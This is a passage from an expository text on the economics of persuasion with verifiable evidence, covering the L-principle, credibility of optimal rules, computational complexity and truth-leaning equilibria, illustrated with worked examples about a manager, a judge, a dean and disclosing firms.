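If the manager never randomizes, a and b are whole numbers. When b is 3, a must be at least 1, and when b is 2, a must be at least 4. In every case a + b is at least 4, so the lowest possible error probability without randomization is 4/32.

*Debates and Decisions* contains a direct proof, which also shows that only a division into three and two achieves this minimum. Each pair that the manager accepts leads to one mistake, so she can accept at most four pairs. Suppose none of them includes Alice. Then each of the six pairs among the other four colleagues leads to a mistake. If the manager accepts the pair, she is wrong when those two are the only supporters. If she rejects it, she is wrong when Alice is the only other supporter. Six mistakes are too many, so at least one accepted pair must include Alice, and the same argument applies to every other colleague.

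Four pairs have only eight places, so at least one colleague belongs to just one pair. Suppose this is Alice, and her partner is Beth. Accepting Alice and Beth adds one mistake. By the reasoning above, each of the three pairs among Christina, Dan and Edward adds another, which makes four. Accepting Beth with Christina, Dan or Edward would add a fifth. Rejecting a pair such as Christina and Dan would also add one, because a sponsor supported by them and Beth would then fail. The manager must therefore accept all three pairs among Christina, Dan and Edward, which leaves Alice and Beth as the group of two.

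### Why random answers do not help

If mistakes could be fractional, a = 0 and b = 10/3 would satisfy a + 3b ≥ 10 with a total of only 3⅓ mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein rule this out by proving that the receiver never gains from accepting a statement with a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the manager always accepts two colleagues of the same sex and accepts a mixed pair half the time. Only sponsors with exactly one man and one woman in favor would bring a mixed pair, because the others either have a same-sex pair or have no pair at all. These sponsors are all undeserving, so the manager does better to always reject mixed pairs.

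The general proof repeats this step. Take an optimal rule for a problem with finitely many types. Let α₁ be the lowest acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, and let α₂ be the next higher one, or 1 if there is none. Let Y be the group of types whose best statements the receiver accepts with probability α₁. Changing this probability to anything between 0 and α₂ affects only the types in Y. Types with a better statement keep using it, and types with no chance of acceptance cannot make the statements accepted with probability α₁.

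If the types in Y are at least as likely to be deserving as undeserving, she can raise α₁ to α₂ without increasing her error. If they are more likely to be undeserving, she can lower α₁ to 0. Either change removes one of the intermediate probabilities, and repeating the step removes them all. The best rule without randomization is therefore as good as any randomized rule. When there are infinitely many types, a rule without randomization can come as close as she likes to the lowest possible error.

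A random check helped in the single-check model because the sender had to make his whole claim before he knew which part he would have to prove. In the 2006 model, the receiver randomizes only after the sender has shown all the evidence he will show, so she learns nothing more by randomizing. Sher proves that a back-and-forth conversation has an advantage over a single statement only because the receiver can request evidence at random.

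The manager could use such requests if she were free to choose whom she meets. Suppose she asks the sponsor to name three supporters and then picks two of them at random for him to bring. A deserving sponsor always succeeds, while one with only two supporters has to name a false third and so succeeds one time in three. The expected number of mistakes over the ten types with two supporters is therefore 3⅓. Sher shows that the L-principle still holds when the receiver makes random requests, so no procedure that uses them can do better. The manager's procedure also treats all five colleagues alike, and Sher suggests that arbitrary categories such as sex are an imperfect substitute for random questioning of this kind.

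An informed opponent can help the listener even more. In their 2001 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein let two debaters with opposite aims each present one of the five facts. The listener makes at least five mistakes if they speak at the same time, but can make as few as three if one replies to the other. Under one optimal rule, the opponent can defeat evidence that Alice is for the project by showing that Beth is against it, but not by showing that Christina is. If the opponent cannot show that Beth is against it, the listener learns that Beth is in favor too. The strength of a reply depends on the argument it answers, much as the students thought, even though the colleagues' opinions are independent of one another.

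### Finding the best rule

Because the receiver does not need to randomize, she can find her best rule by solving the following problem:

minimize the sum of p(x)μ(x) over all types x,

subject to the L-principle for every L, and μ(x) = 0 or 1 for every x.

This is an *integer program* because the unknowns must be whole numbers. As with the linear program for the single-check model, no rule can do better than its solution. The remaining step is to find a rule that does as well.

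Glazer and Rubinstein have the receiver accept a statement if at least one deserving type with μ = 0 can make it and no undeserving type with μ = 0 can. Undeserving types with μ = 0 therefore cannot persuade her. Every deserving type with μ = 0 can, because otherwise each of his statements could also be made by some undeserving type with μ = 0. He and those undeserving types would then form an L with no errors, which the L-principle rules out.

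### How hard is the calculation?

Large problems are difficult to solve because the unknowns must be whole numbers. Sher showed that finding the best rule without randomization is NP-hard in general. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, give a simple example based on his proof. Suppose each deserving applicant holds two certificates and can show one of them. For each certificate, there is also an undeserving applicant who holds only that one. All applicants are equally likely. Each certificate the receiver accepts lets in one undeserving applicant, so it is optimal for her to accept the smallest collection that includes at least one certificate from every deserving applicant. Finding this collection is the *vertex cover* problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

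Hoefer and colleagues also ask how close an efficient method can come to the best rule. They measure this by the receiver's probability of deciding correctly, so a method with a factor of 2 makes her at least half as likely to be right as the best rule does. She can achieve this by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is right more often. Guaranteeing a factor of 2 − ε is NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0. In the cases used to prove this, half the senders deserve acceptance, and it is NP-hard to tell whether the best rule is almost always right or right only slightly more than half the time.

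These are worst cases, and many problems have features that make them easier. One such feature, which Sher calls *foresight*, is that every deserving type has a statement that is hardest to forge, meaning that any undeserving type who can make it can also make all of that deserving type's other statements. The receiver then needs to consider only that statement from each deserving type, and she can find the best rule quickly by solving a standard network flow problem. She also gains nothing from making random requests. The manager's problem lacks foresight, because some undeserving sponsors can bring Alice and Beth but not Beth and Christina, while others can bring Beth and Christina but not Alice and Beth.

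Hoefer and colleagues also study a sender who commits in advance to what he will show in each case, after which the receiver responds as she likes. He wants to maximize the probability that she accepts. The hard part is choosing which statements should persuade her. Once he has chosen, he can use a linear program to find how often each type should make them.

The table gives the best factor they can guarantee with an efficient method, and what they know to be NP-hard. Some of these results follow from Sher's. There are n types and k statements, and ε is any fixed positive number. "Exact" means finding the best solution. A *strongly* NP-hard problem remains hard even when the numbers in it are small, while the proof of *weak* NP-hardness relies on large ones.

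| Restriction | Receiver commits: guaranteed | Receiver commits: NP-hard | Sender commits: guaranteed | Sender commits: NP-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 − ε | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
| Each type has at most two statements | 1.1 | some factor above 1 | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
| Each type has at most d statements | 2 − 1/d² | some factor above 1 | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
| Each undeserving type has one statement | 2 | some factor above 1 | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
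| Each deserving type has one statement | exact | – | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
| Foresight | exact | – | 2n | k^(1 − ε) |
| Only one undeserving type | exact | – | exact | – |
| Only one deserving type | exact | – | 1 + ε | exact (strongly) |
| Every type can make some common statement, such as silence | 2 | 2 − ε | exact | – |
| Each type can prove anything true about himself | exact | – | exact | – |
| For any two statements, the sets of types that can make them are nested or disjoint | exact | – | exact | – |
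| For any two types, their sets of statements are nested or disjoint | exact | – | 2n | exact (weakly) |

Letting every type stay silent makes the sender's problem easy but leaves the receiver's as hard as before. A sender who commits can use silence in place of all his persuasive statements. A receiver who accepts silence accepts every type, and if she rejects it, she still has to decide which other statements to accept.

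All these results assume a receiver who allows for the sender's motives. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considered one who takes the facts she hears at face value. The sender chooses which facts to reveal to raise her belief in some claim above a threshold. Choosing them can be difficult because each new fact may change what the others imply. Wojtowicz argued that it is NP-hard to tell whether any selection of facts will work, but Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found a mistake in the proof. The proof set the threshold at complete certainty, where the problem is easy because revealing every fact proves the claim if any selection does. Grastien gave a new proof, with a threshold below certainty, that the problem is NP-hard in general.

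When neither side can commit, Hoefer and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium efficiently, again by solving a series of network-flow problems. This equilibrium may not be the best one for the receiver. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that some equilibrium does as well for her as her best rule would, so finding her best equilibrium is as hard as finding that rule.

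## Would the receiver keep to her rule if she were free to change it?

In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper, a television producer wants a guest for a news show who has strong views, on either side. A candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender with probability 0.3 and ignorant with probability 0.3. Hawks can make a hawkish statement, doves a dovish one and pretenders either. Anyone can stay silent, and the ignorant can do nothing else. Every candidate wants to appear, but the producer wants only hawks and doves.

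Suppose the receiver uses a statement only to rule out the types who could not have made it. A dovish statement leaves doves and pretenders, so the chance that she is facing a dove is 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent, and she rejects him. She rejects hawkish statements for the same reason, and she rejects silence because only 40 per cent of all candidates are suitable. Her error probability is 0.4. If she instead accepted anyone who made either statement, she would be wrong only about the pretenders, and her error probability would fall to 0.3.

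Whether she would keep to this rule without commitment depends on what the pretenders say. If they all pose as doves, a dovish statement again comes from a dove only 40 per cent of the time, and she would rather reject it. If half pose as doves and half as hawks, each statement is sincere with probability 0.2/0.35, or 4/7, so she is happy to accept both. Glazer and Rubinstein call the equal split a knife-edge condition, but in this example the rule survives as long as between one-third and two-thirds of the pretenders make each statement.

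A rule is *credible* if the game without commitment has a sequential equilibrium in which the receiver follows it. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule in their 2006 model is credible when there are finitely many types. For their 2004 single-check model, they proved that the optimal mechanisms they build from a solution to their linear program are credible.

### Why this is surprising

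Someone who moves first and can commit usually gains by binding herself to do something she will later regret. For example, a firm that commits to a large output makes its rival produce less, but once the rival has cut back, the firm would like to cut back too. Glazer and Rubinstein comment that it is quite rare for a principal to still want to follow her best incentive scheme after the agent has moved. In 2006 they knew of no general theorem that explained why the receiver would still want to follow her best rule in this setting.

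Some optimal rules pass this test easily. The manager who accepts two women or two men would keep to her rule whichever pair the sponsor brings when he has a choice. If he brings Alice and Beth, they may be the project's only supporters, but it is twice as likely that exactly one of the men supports it too, and in either case the sponsor had no other acceptable pair to bring. If sponsors with more supporters also bring this pair, it is even more likely that the sponsor is deserving. A mixed pair always comes from an undeserving sponsor, so she would still reject it.

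In other problems, credibility depends on how the sender chooses between messages that serve him equally well. Suppose the receiver should accept when two values between 0 and 1 sum to at least 1, and her best rule is to accept anyone who shows a value of at least 2/3. Suppose also that every sender shows his higher value. If she sees 0.6, the other value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the sender deserves acceptance only if it is at least 0.4. The chance of that is one in three, so she is right to reject him. But a sender whose values are both below 2/3 is rejected whichever one he shows. If all such senders showed their lower value instead, a value of 0.6 would come only from senders whose other value was between 0.6 and 2/3. She would then want to break her rule, because all of them deserve acceptance.

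To prove credibility in general, one has to find a strategy that is best for the sender and also makes the receiver's rule best for the receiver.

### How the dual program supplies the sender's strategy

In the single-check model, Glazer and Rubinstein get this strategy from the dual of their linear program. The original program finds the smallest error probabilities that satisfy the L-principle. The dual gives each L a weight λ(L) and solves

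maximize the sum of λ(L) over all L's,

subject to λ(L) ≥ 0 for every L, and, for every type x, the weights of the L's that contain x adding up to at most p(x).

The dual in effect packs as many L's as possible into the available probability. The non-overlapping L's used to prove various mechanisms optimal were packings of this kind. By a standard theorem, the two programs have the same value, so the total weight of the best packing equals the lowest error probability.

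The weights also determine how undeserving senders should lie. A deserving sender tells the truth. For each L that contains x, an undeserving sender of type x claims to be the deserving type in L with probability λ(L)/p(x). The dual constraint ensures that these probabilities sum to at most 1, and he tells the truth with any probability left over.

In the example of the judge who should release the suspect only if two witnesses differ, suppose each witness has three possible testimonies. The best packing then gives a weight of 1/18 to each of the three L's whose deserving types are (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3). Each agreeing pair has probability 1/9 and belongs to two of these L's. If both witnesses said 1, the lawyer therefore claims (1, 2) half the time and (1, 3) the other half. He likewise divides his claims equally between (1, 2) and (2, 3) if both said 2, and between (1, 3) and (2, 3)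 if both said 3.

When the judge hears (1, 3), the claim is true with probability 1/2. With probability 1/4 both witnesses said 1, and with probability 1/4 both said 3. Investigating either witness exposes one of the two possible lies and misses the other, so she errs with probability 1/4. Releasing or holding the suspect without investigating would be wrong half the time. She is therefore willing to toss a coin to decide which witness to investigate, as the optimal mechanism requires.

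Tossing a coin to choose which witness to investigate is a best response for the receiver only if investigating either one would catch equally many lies. If only lawyers whose witnesses both said 1 falsely claimed (1, 3), she would do better to always investigate the second witness, because that would catch them all.

The dual produces this balance in every problem, because each L whose deserving type is (i, j) adds equal probability to the liars who share his first aspect and the liars who share his second. The receiver therefore has no reason to prefer one check to the other. The constraint for (i, j) himself makes the truthful sender at least as likely as either kind of liar, so checking is at least as good as rejecting outright.

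Some optimal mechanisms also reject a deserving type half the time without checking him. For such a type, linear programming theory implies that the constraint holds with equality, so the truthful sender and the two kinds of liar each have probability 1/3. Rejecting the claim, checking aspect 1 and checking aspect 2 are then each wrong with probability 1/3, so the receiver is willing to randomize as the mechanism prescribes.

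Glazer and Rubinstein do not think credibility is crucial to a mechanism's plausibility, since the receiver may keep to her rule for other reasons, for example to protect her reputation. They also warn that sequential equilibrium is a weak test in this model because it does not restrict what the receiver believes after an unexpected message.

Sher extended the proof in 2014 to longer exchanges in which the receiver requests evidence after hearing a claim. The dual of his larger program again yields the sender's strategy. In his example, the receiver should accept if the number of 1s among three aspects is even. Suppose an undeserving sender picks one aspect at random and lies about it. Half of all claims are then true, and the false ones are equally likely to be wrong about each aspect. Whichever aspect the receiver checks, she catches a third of the liars, so she has no reason to depart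 from choosing at random. Her error probability is 1/3, the same as with commitment.

### Crossing the river

Glazer and Rubinstein restate the persuasion problem of the 2006 model as one about bridges. Types become groups of people who want to cross a river, and statements become bridges. Each person can use only some of the bridges. The receiver becomes a guard who decides which bridges to open but cannot tell the deserving from the undeserving. She wants to maximize the number of deserving people who cross minus the number of undeserving people who do, which amounts to minimizing her errors.

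The receiver's policy is credible if people can divide themselves among the bridges so that three conditions hold. Everyone who can use an open bridge must choose one. Each open bridge must carry at least as many welcome people as unwelcome ones, or she would want to shut it. Each shut bridge must have at least as many unwelcome people waiting at it as welcome ones, or she would want to open it.

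The argument starts with an optimal policy and the way people could distribute themselves that comes closest to meeting these conditions. If an open bridge still carries more unwelcome people than welcome ones, there are two possibilities.

- Some of the unwelcome people there can move to an open bridge with a surplus of welcome people. They may do this directly, or they may move to a balanced bridge while unwelcome people from that bridge move on to another. Either way, the distribution comes closer to meeting the conditions, although it was supposed to be the closest already.
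- No such chain of moves exists. The guard can then shut the overcrowded bridge along with every balanced bridge that the chains reach. None of the unwelcome people on these bridges can cross anywhere else, while some of the welcome people may be able to. More unwelcome than welcome people were using these bridges, so she gains by shutting them, although her policy was supposed to be optimal.

Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no open bridge can have an unwelcome majority. A similar argument rules out shut bridges where too many welcome people are waiting. Either unwelcome people can move there from other shut bridges, or the guard would gain by opening some of the shut bridges. If the policy opens bridges with probabilities between 0 and 1, the comparison is between bridges that are equally likely to be open.

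Suppose that of 100 candidates, 20 hawks, 20 doves and 30 pretenders come to the producer's two open bridges. If all the pretenders take the doves' bridge, it carries 20 welcome people and 30 unwelcome ones, while the hawks' bridge carries only 20 welcome people. Moving between 10 and 20 pretenders to the hawks' bridge leaves each bridge with at least as many welcome people as unwelcome ones. With 50 pretenders, no distribution would achieve this. But they would then outnumber the 40 hawks and doves, so opening both bridges would not have been her best policy.

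The proof shows why commitment has no value here. If undeserving senders can divide themselves among the persuasive statements so that no statement attracts too many of them, the receiver is willing to accept each one. Otherwise, she could have made fewer mistakes with a rule that rejected some of those statements, so her original rule was not optimal.

### When there are three possible decisions

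The result can fail when the receiver has more than two actions. Glazer and Rubinstein give a small example, retold here as a story about jobs. A firm can offer an applicant a senior post, a junior post or nothing. Four in ten applicants suit the senior post and have no evidence to show. The other six in ten suit the junior post and have a record that proves it, which they can withhold. Every applicant prefers the senior post to the junior one and the junior one to nothing. The firm gets 1 for putting an applicant in the right post, −1 for putting him in the wrong one and 0 for making no offer.

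Suppose the firm commits to giving the junior post to anyone who shows the record and nothing to anyone who does not. Applicants with a record show it, because the junior post is better than nothing. The firm gets 1 from each of them and 0 from the rest, for an average of 0.6. Every other rule that assigns a definite action to each message gives the firm a lower average.

Without commitment, the firm would not keep to this rule. Only applicants who suit the senior post would show no record, so the firm would want to give them that post. But then all applicants would hide their records.

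To find what the firm can get without commitment, let r be the share of junior-post applicants who hide their records. Of all applicants, 0.4 have no record and 0.6r hide one.

If r is below 2/3, most people without a record suit the senior post, so the firm gives it to them. Anyone who shows a record gets the junior post. Every applicant with a record would then prefer to hide it, so r would have to be 1, which contradicts the assumption that r is below 2/3.

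If r is above 2/3, most people without a record suit the junior post, and the firm gives that post to everyone. It is right for 60% of applicants and wrong for 40%, so its payoff is 0.2.

If r is exactly 2/3, the firm expects 0 from people without a record, whatever it offers them. It gets 1 from each applicant who shows a record. These applicants make up a third of 0.6, so the firm again gets 0.2.

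The firm therefore gets 0.2 in every equilibrium, a third of what it gets by committing. It could get the same payoff by giving everyone the junior post without looking at any evidence.

The firm can gain still more by committing to a lottery. Suppose applicants value the junior post exactly half as much as the senior one. The firm could offer anyone without a record an even chance of the senior post or nothing. Applicants with a record would be willing to show it and take the junior post, since the lottery is worth no more to them. The firm would then also fill the senior post correctly half the time, raising its average payoff to 0.8. Commitment and randomizing over the final decision both help the receiver here, although neither does when there are only two actions.

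### The concavity condition

Sher (2011) showed in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* that the receiver gains nothing from commitment or randomization if her utility is a concave transformation of the sender's, however many actions she has. This condition holds if, for every type, the graph of the receiver's payoff from each action against the sender's utility from that action is concave, so that it never bends upward.

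With two actions, the graph has only two points, which a straight line joins, so the condition always holds and Glazer and Rubinstein did not need to assume it. In the job example, the applicant's utility is 0 from no post, 1/2 from the junior post and 1 from the senior post. For someone who suits the senior post, the firm's payoffs at those points are 0, −1 and 1. The graph falls and then rises, so it is not concave. This would remain true if the applicant's utility from the junior post were any other number between 0 and 1.

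Concavity matters because it makes lotteries unattractive to the receiver. If the graphs are concave and she can choose any action on a scale, she can replace a lottery with a single action that the sender likes equally well. His incentives stay the same, and she is at least as well off whatever the sender's type.

Hart and colleagues gave a weaker condition in a 2015 version of their paper. For each level of utility the receiver might give the sender, there must be one reward, possibly a lottery, that is best for her *whatever his type is*. Concavity guarantees this, because the best reward is then never a lottery. The condition also holds when all the graphs are convex, because she then always does best with a lottery between the two extreme rewards. It holds with only two actions too, because only one lottery provides each level of utility.

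The job example fails this condition too. The applicant values the junior post and an even chance of the senior post equally, but the firm prefers to give the junior post to someone who suits it and the even chance to someone who suits the senior post. When the receiver's preference between two rewards that the sender values equally depends on the sender's type, she can use them to separate types she could not otherwise tell apart.

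The sender's attitude to risk therefore matters once lotteries are possible. Suppose half of all workers are worth $30 an hour and have no papers, and the other half are worth $10 and have papers that prove it. The employer's loss is the square of the difference between the wage and the worker's worth. If she must set a single wage for each message, she can do no better than pay everyone $20, for an average loss of 100. She also pays everyone $20 without commitment, because the $10 workers hide their papers.

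Now suppose the workers' utility is the logarithm of the wage, which makes a wage close to zero very bad for them. The employer could commit to paying anyone without papers $30 with probability 0.9 and $0.0005 otherwise. A $10 worker finds this gamble slightly worse than a sure $10, so he shows his papers and she pays him $10. She loses only when a $30 worker draws the low wage, and her average loss falls to 45. The scheme is unrealistic as a wage policy, and she would abandon it as soon as a worker came without papers, because she would then know he was worth $30. But it shows that a receiver with a smooth, single-peaked payoff may still gain from commitment if she can use lotteries.

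For this reason, Hart and colleagues' main theorem covers only definite rewards. They moved the case of random rewards to a companion paper, *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards* (2016).

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, generalized the results of Glazer and Rubinstein, Sher, and Hart and colleagues. Their result also covers evidence that the sender cannot fully predict, such as the testimony of a witness whom a lawyer calls. It requires stronger assumptions about the receiver's preferences than their earlier work did. These assumptions again rule nothing out when there are only two outcomes, so an employer who either hires or rejects does not need commitment even if the evidence is partly random.

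### Other equilibria may be worse

These results compare the best rule with the best equilibrium. No equilibrium can beat the best rule, because a receiver who can commit could announce her strategy from any equilibrium as her rule. Credibility means that at least one equilibrium does as well as the best rule, though others may do worse.

The producer's problem has another equilibrium, in which every candidate stays silent and she rejects them all because only 40 per cent are suitable. If someone did speak, she would take him for a pretender and reject him too, so a hawk gains nothing by speaking. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief because nobody speaks in this equilibrium. Her error probability is 0.4, the same as when she took statements literally.

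The judge can also end up in a worse equilibrium. If the lawyer's claims are unrelated to what the witnesses said, she has no reason to listen to the lawyer. Investigating one witness is also uninformative by itself, so she releases every suspect and errs with probability 1/3, twice as often as under her best mechanism.

Hart and colleagues object that, in the settings of Glazer and Rubinstein and of Sher, there is no good reason to expect the parties to play the best equilibrium rather than another. Commitment can therefore still help the producer. If she publicly commits to accepting anyone who takes a side, hawks and doves know that speaking will get them accepted, so the equilibrium in which everyone stays silent disappears.

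## When does the game without commitment reach the same outcome as the best rule?

In what Hart and colleagues call an *evidence game*, the receiver chooses a number, such as a salary, and the sender wants it to be as high as possible. They showed that in these games a mild assumption about honesty removes bad equilibria like the one in which the producer's candidates all stay silent. All the remaining equilibria give the same outcome as the receiver's best rule.

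### Who can pass for whom

There are finitely many types, and type t has probability p(t). Each type holds a set of pieces of evidence. He can show all of it, or he can show only what some type s with less evidence would have, and so pass for s. Write L(t) for the set of types that t can pass for, including himself. Hart and colleagues make two assumptions about these sets:

- *Reflexivity*: t is in L(t). Every type can show everything he has, which they call telling the whole truth.
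- *Transitivity*: if s is in L(t) and r is in L(s), then r is in L(t). Suppose someone with two letters can pass for someone with one, who can pass for someone with none. Then the person with two letters can also pass for someone with none.

These assumptions give the types an evidence order. The order need not rank every pair, since someone who holds only a diploma and someone who holds only a reference cannot pass for each other. The assumptions rule out the case of the manager who had time to meet only two colleagues, because a sponsor with three supporters could not show her all of them.

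Ranking higher in the evidence order does not imply a higher value. For example, a professor with a letter rejecting his latest paper has more evidence than he would without it, but the letter counts against him.

If the receiver chooses x, the sender's payoff is x whatever his type, and hers is hₜ(x). Her payoffs must be *single-peaked*. This means that for every belief q she might hold about his type, her expected payoff

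h_q(x) = the sum of q(t)hₜ(x) over all types t

rises until x reaches some best number v(q) and falls after that. The value of type t is the peak of hₜ. If her loss is the square of her error, then hₜ(x) = −(x − v(t))² and v(q) is the average value under q. The assumption also allows for a receiver who minds paying too little more than paying too much. It implies that the best number for a mixed group lies between the best numbers for its parts, and the proof below uses this several times.

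### The professor and the dean

A dean wants to pay a professor as close to his value as possible, and her loss is the square of the difference. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60. A quarter have a letter accepting a paper and are worth 90, and the other quarter have a letter rejecting one and are worth 30. Professors can show their letters or hide them.

Suppose first that the dean cannot commit. A professor with an acceptance shows it and earns 90, because nobody else could have shown it. A professor with a rejection hides it. Of those who show nothing, two-thirds therefore have no evidence and one-third are hiding a rejection, so the dean pays them their average value, 50. This is the only sequential equilibrium, and the dean's expected loss is 150.

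Now suppose she can announce salaries in advance. If she offered 60 for silence and 30 for a rejection letter, as she would like to, professors with rejections would hide them and take the 60, and her expected loss would rise to 225. To make them show their letters, she must pay at least as much for a rejection as for silence. She could pay 55 for a rejection and 50 for silence, and would then know which professors had rejections. But she would be paying the least valuable professors more than those with no evidence. Cutting the 55 to 50 would bring their pay closer to their value without changing anyone else's.

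The best rule therefore pays both types the same, and the best single salary for them is 50. She can pay professors with acceptances 90, because they are worth more than the silent ones and will show the letters that prove it. She pays the same salaries without commitment.

### An equilibrium in which nobody shows anything

Hart and colleagues then change the example. Now 20 per cent of all professors have only an acceptance, with a value of 102, and 5 per cent have both an acceptance and a rejection, with a value of 42. These two types still average 90 together, and the other professors are unchanged. A professor with both letters can pass for any other type.

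In one equilibrium, similar to the previous one, everyone with an acceptance letter shows only that letter and earns 90, and everyone else shows nothing and earns 50. The dean's expected loss is 294.

In another equilibrium, no professor shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor did show an acceptance, she would suspect him of hiding a rejection and pay him no more than 60. To justify this, she must believe there is at least a 70 per cent chance that he also has a rejection, although only 20 per cent of professors with an acceptance do. Sequential equilibrium permits this belief, just as it allowed the producer to believe that anyone who spoke was a pretender. The dean's expected loss is 594, about twice as high.

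Game theorists have proposed stricter tests for beliefs after unexpected messages, such as the *intuitive criterion* and the *D1 condition*. Roughly, these base beliefs on which types could gain from sending the message. They don't help here because everyone earns 60. A salary above 60 would equally tempt both types of professor who have an acceptance, so the tests give the dean no reason to rule out the type who also has a rejection.

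She could instead assume that an unexpected acceptance comes from the two types in their usual proportions. She would then pay 90 for it, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. But Hart and colleagues show that in some evidence games, bad equilibria remain even under this assumption.

### Truth-leaning equilibrium

Their own solution starts from two small changes to the game. A sender of type t receives a tiny bonus ε(t) for telling the whole truth, and must tell it with at least some tiny probability δ(t). An equilibrium of the original game is *truth-leaning* if it is a limit of equilibria of these changed games as all the bonuses and minimum probabilities shrink to zero. The bonus represents a slight preference for honesty, and the minimum probability allows for people who tell the truth without calculating whether it helps them, or who attach a document by mistake.

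Two conditions on the original game are usually easier to work with. Let σ(s|t) be the probability that type t sends message s, which means showing the evidence of type s, and let ρ(s) be the receiver's response to s.

- *Tie-breaking*: if ρ(t) is the highest reward that type t can get from any message in L(t), then σ(t|t) = 1. When a sender can do no better than tell the whole truth, he tells it.
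- *Face value*: if nobody sends s in equilibrium, then ρ(s) = v(s). The receiver responds to unexpected evidence as if the sender had nothing else.

Hart and colleagues prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium gives the same rewards as some equilibrium that satisfies both conditions.

The face-value condition follows from the bonus, the minimum probability and transitivity. Suppose nobody chooses to send s. Then type s must have a better message r, since otherwise the bonus would lead him to tell the whole truth. Anyone else who can send s can also send r, so nobody else wants to send s. Type s still has to send it occasionally in the changed game, but no other type does, so a receiver who sees s knows that it came from him.

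In the dean's problem, the dean must now pay 102 if a professor unexpectedly shows an acceptance. Every professor who has one would then show it, so silence by all is not a truth-leaning equilibrium. The equilibrium with salaries of 90 and 50 is truth-leaning. The unexpected messages in it are a rejection alone, for which she would pay 30, and both letters together, for which she would pay 42. At these salaries, no professor who could send either message would want to.

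### The equivalence theorem

Hart and colleagues prove that every evidence game has a truth-leaning equilibrium and that each type's reward is the same in all such equilibria. They also prove that these rewards are uniquely optimal for a receiver who can commit to a definite reward for each message.

Glazer and Rubinstein's result guaranteed only that some equilibrium does as well as the best rule. Here, every truth-leaning equilibrium does.

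When the receiver's loss is the square of her error, the average reward equals the average value in every equilibrium, so her gain does not lower the sender's average reward. The dean pays 60 on average whether everyone is silent or the professors with acceptances show them, but in the truth-leaning equilibrium more of the money goes to the professors who are worth more.

**No type imitates a less valuable one.** The proof starts with an equilibrium that satisfies the tie-breaking and face-value conditions. If any type sends message s, then s is also optimal for type s, because by transitivity any type that can send s can also send every message available to type s. The tie-breaking condition then requires type s to send s with certainty.

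Suppose type t imitates type s. Since t is not always telling the whole truth, nobody can be sending message t. By the face-value condition, he would get v(t) if he sent it. By the tie-breaking condition, he must strictly prefer to send s, so ρ(s) > v(t). The same is true of everyone who imitates s, so each of them gets more than his value. But ρ(s) is the best number for the whole group that sends s, so it cannot exceed the values of all its members. Type s must therefore be worth at least ρ(s), which gives

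v(s) ≥ ρ(s) > v(t).

In the uninformative equilibrium above, by contrast, a professor worth 102 passes for one worth 60.

**If every type sends the same message, separating them cannot help the receiver.** Consider a group T in which every type can pass for s. Let v(T) be the receiver's best single reward for the whole group, and suppose that the best reward for each type other than s, taken alone, is below v(T). Hart and colleagues show that a receiver who can commit does best to give everyone in the group v(T).

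Every type can pass for s, so any rule must give each type at least as much as s gets. Take a best rule, let α be the lowest reward it gives, and let R be the set of types who get α, which includes s. If α were not v(R), the best number for R, the receiver could do better by moving α slightly toward v(R) without changing anyone's behaviour. So α = v(R). The types outside R are all worth less than v(T), and leaving them out cannot make the best number lower than v(T). Therefore α is at least v(T).

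Every type except s has a value below this, so giving any of them more than α would only increase the receiver's loss. The best rule must give every type α. Since v(T) is the best single number for the group, α must equal v(T).

**The equilibrium divides into such groups.** For each message s in use, one group consists of type s and the types who imitate him. If a type sometimes sends one message and sometimes another, we divide his probability between the groups accordingly. The receiver's expected payoff from any set of rewards π(t) is then

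the sum over s of Pr(s) × [the sum over t of q(t|s)hₜ(π(t))],

where Pr(s) is the probability of message s and q(t|s) is the share of type t among those who send it. The first part of the proof ensures that each group meets the conditions of the second. The receiver therefore could not improve on ρ(s) even if she were free to make a separate rule for each group. A single rule for everyone has to satisfy all the same constraints and possibly others, so it cannot do better either.

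In the dean's second example, the best single salary is 90 for the group of professors with an acceptance and 50 for the group with no evidence or only a rejection.

### When the sender has to randomize

Another example from Hart and colleagues has three equally likely types, with values 0, 2 and 3. The type worth 0 holds documents A and B, the type worth 2 holds only A, and the type worth 3 holds only B. Each type must show at least one document, and the receiver's loss is again the square of her error.

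The worthless type will not show both documents, because that would earn him 0. If he always showed B, it would earn 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, while A would earn 2. He would then prefer A. But if he always showed A, it would earn 1 and B would earn 3. In equilibrium he must be indifferent, which happens when he shows A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5. The rewards are then

2/(1 + 1/5) = 3/(1 + 4/5) = 5/3,

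so all three types get 5/3.

A receiver who could commit might try paying 2 for A and 3 for B. The worthless type would then show B and collect 3, and the receiver's expected loss would be 3. By the theorem, it is optimal for her to pay 5/3 for either document, which reduces her expected loss to 14/9, or about 1.56.

Some other evidence games have several truth-leaning equilibria, which differ in how imitators divide themselves among messages. But the rewards are the same in all of them, so it doesn't matter to either side which one is played.

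### Managers who report only their successes

Shin (2003), in *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, studied a firm whose manager may know the results of some of its projects. The manager's type is a pair (s, f), where s is the number of successes he knows of and f the number of failures. He can reveal as many of each as he likes. The firm's value falls with f, and the average value of all types with s successes, v̄(s), rises with s.

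Shin focused on what he called the *sanitizing* equilibrium, in which the manager reveals every success and hides every failure. Investors who see s successes therefore value the firm at v̄(s).

Suppose there are two projects, each equally likely to succeed or fail. A success is worth $10 million and a failure nothing, and the manager learns each result with probability 3/4. Of the managers who know of no success, 16 per cent know nothing, and their firms are worth $10 million on average. Another 48 per cent know of one failure, and their firms are worth $5 million on average. The remaining 36 per cent know of two failures, and their firms are worth nothing. Investors therefore value a silent manager's firm at the average across all three groups, $4 million.

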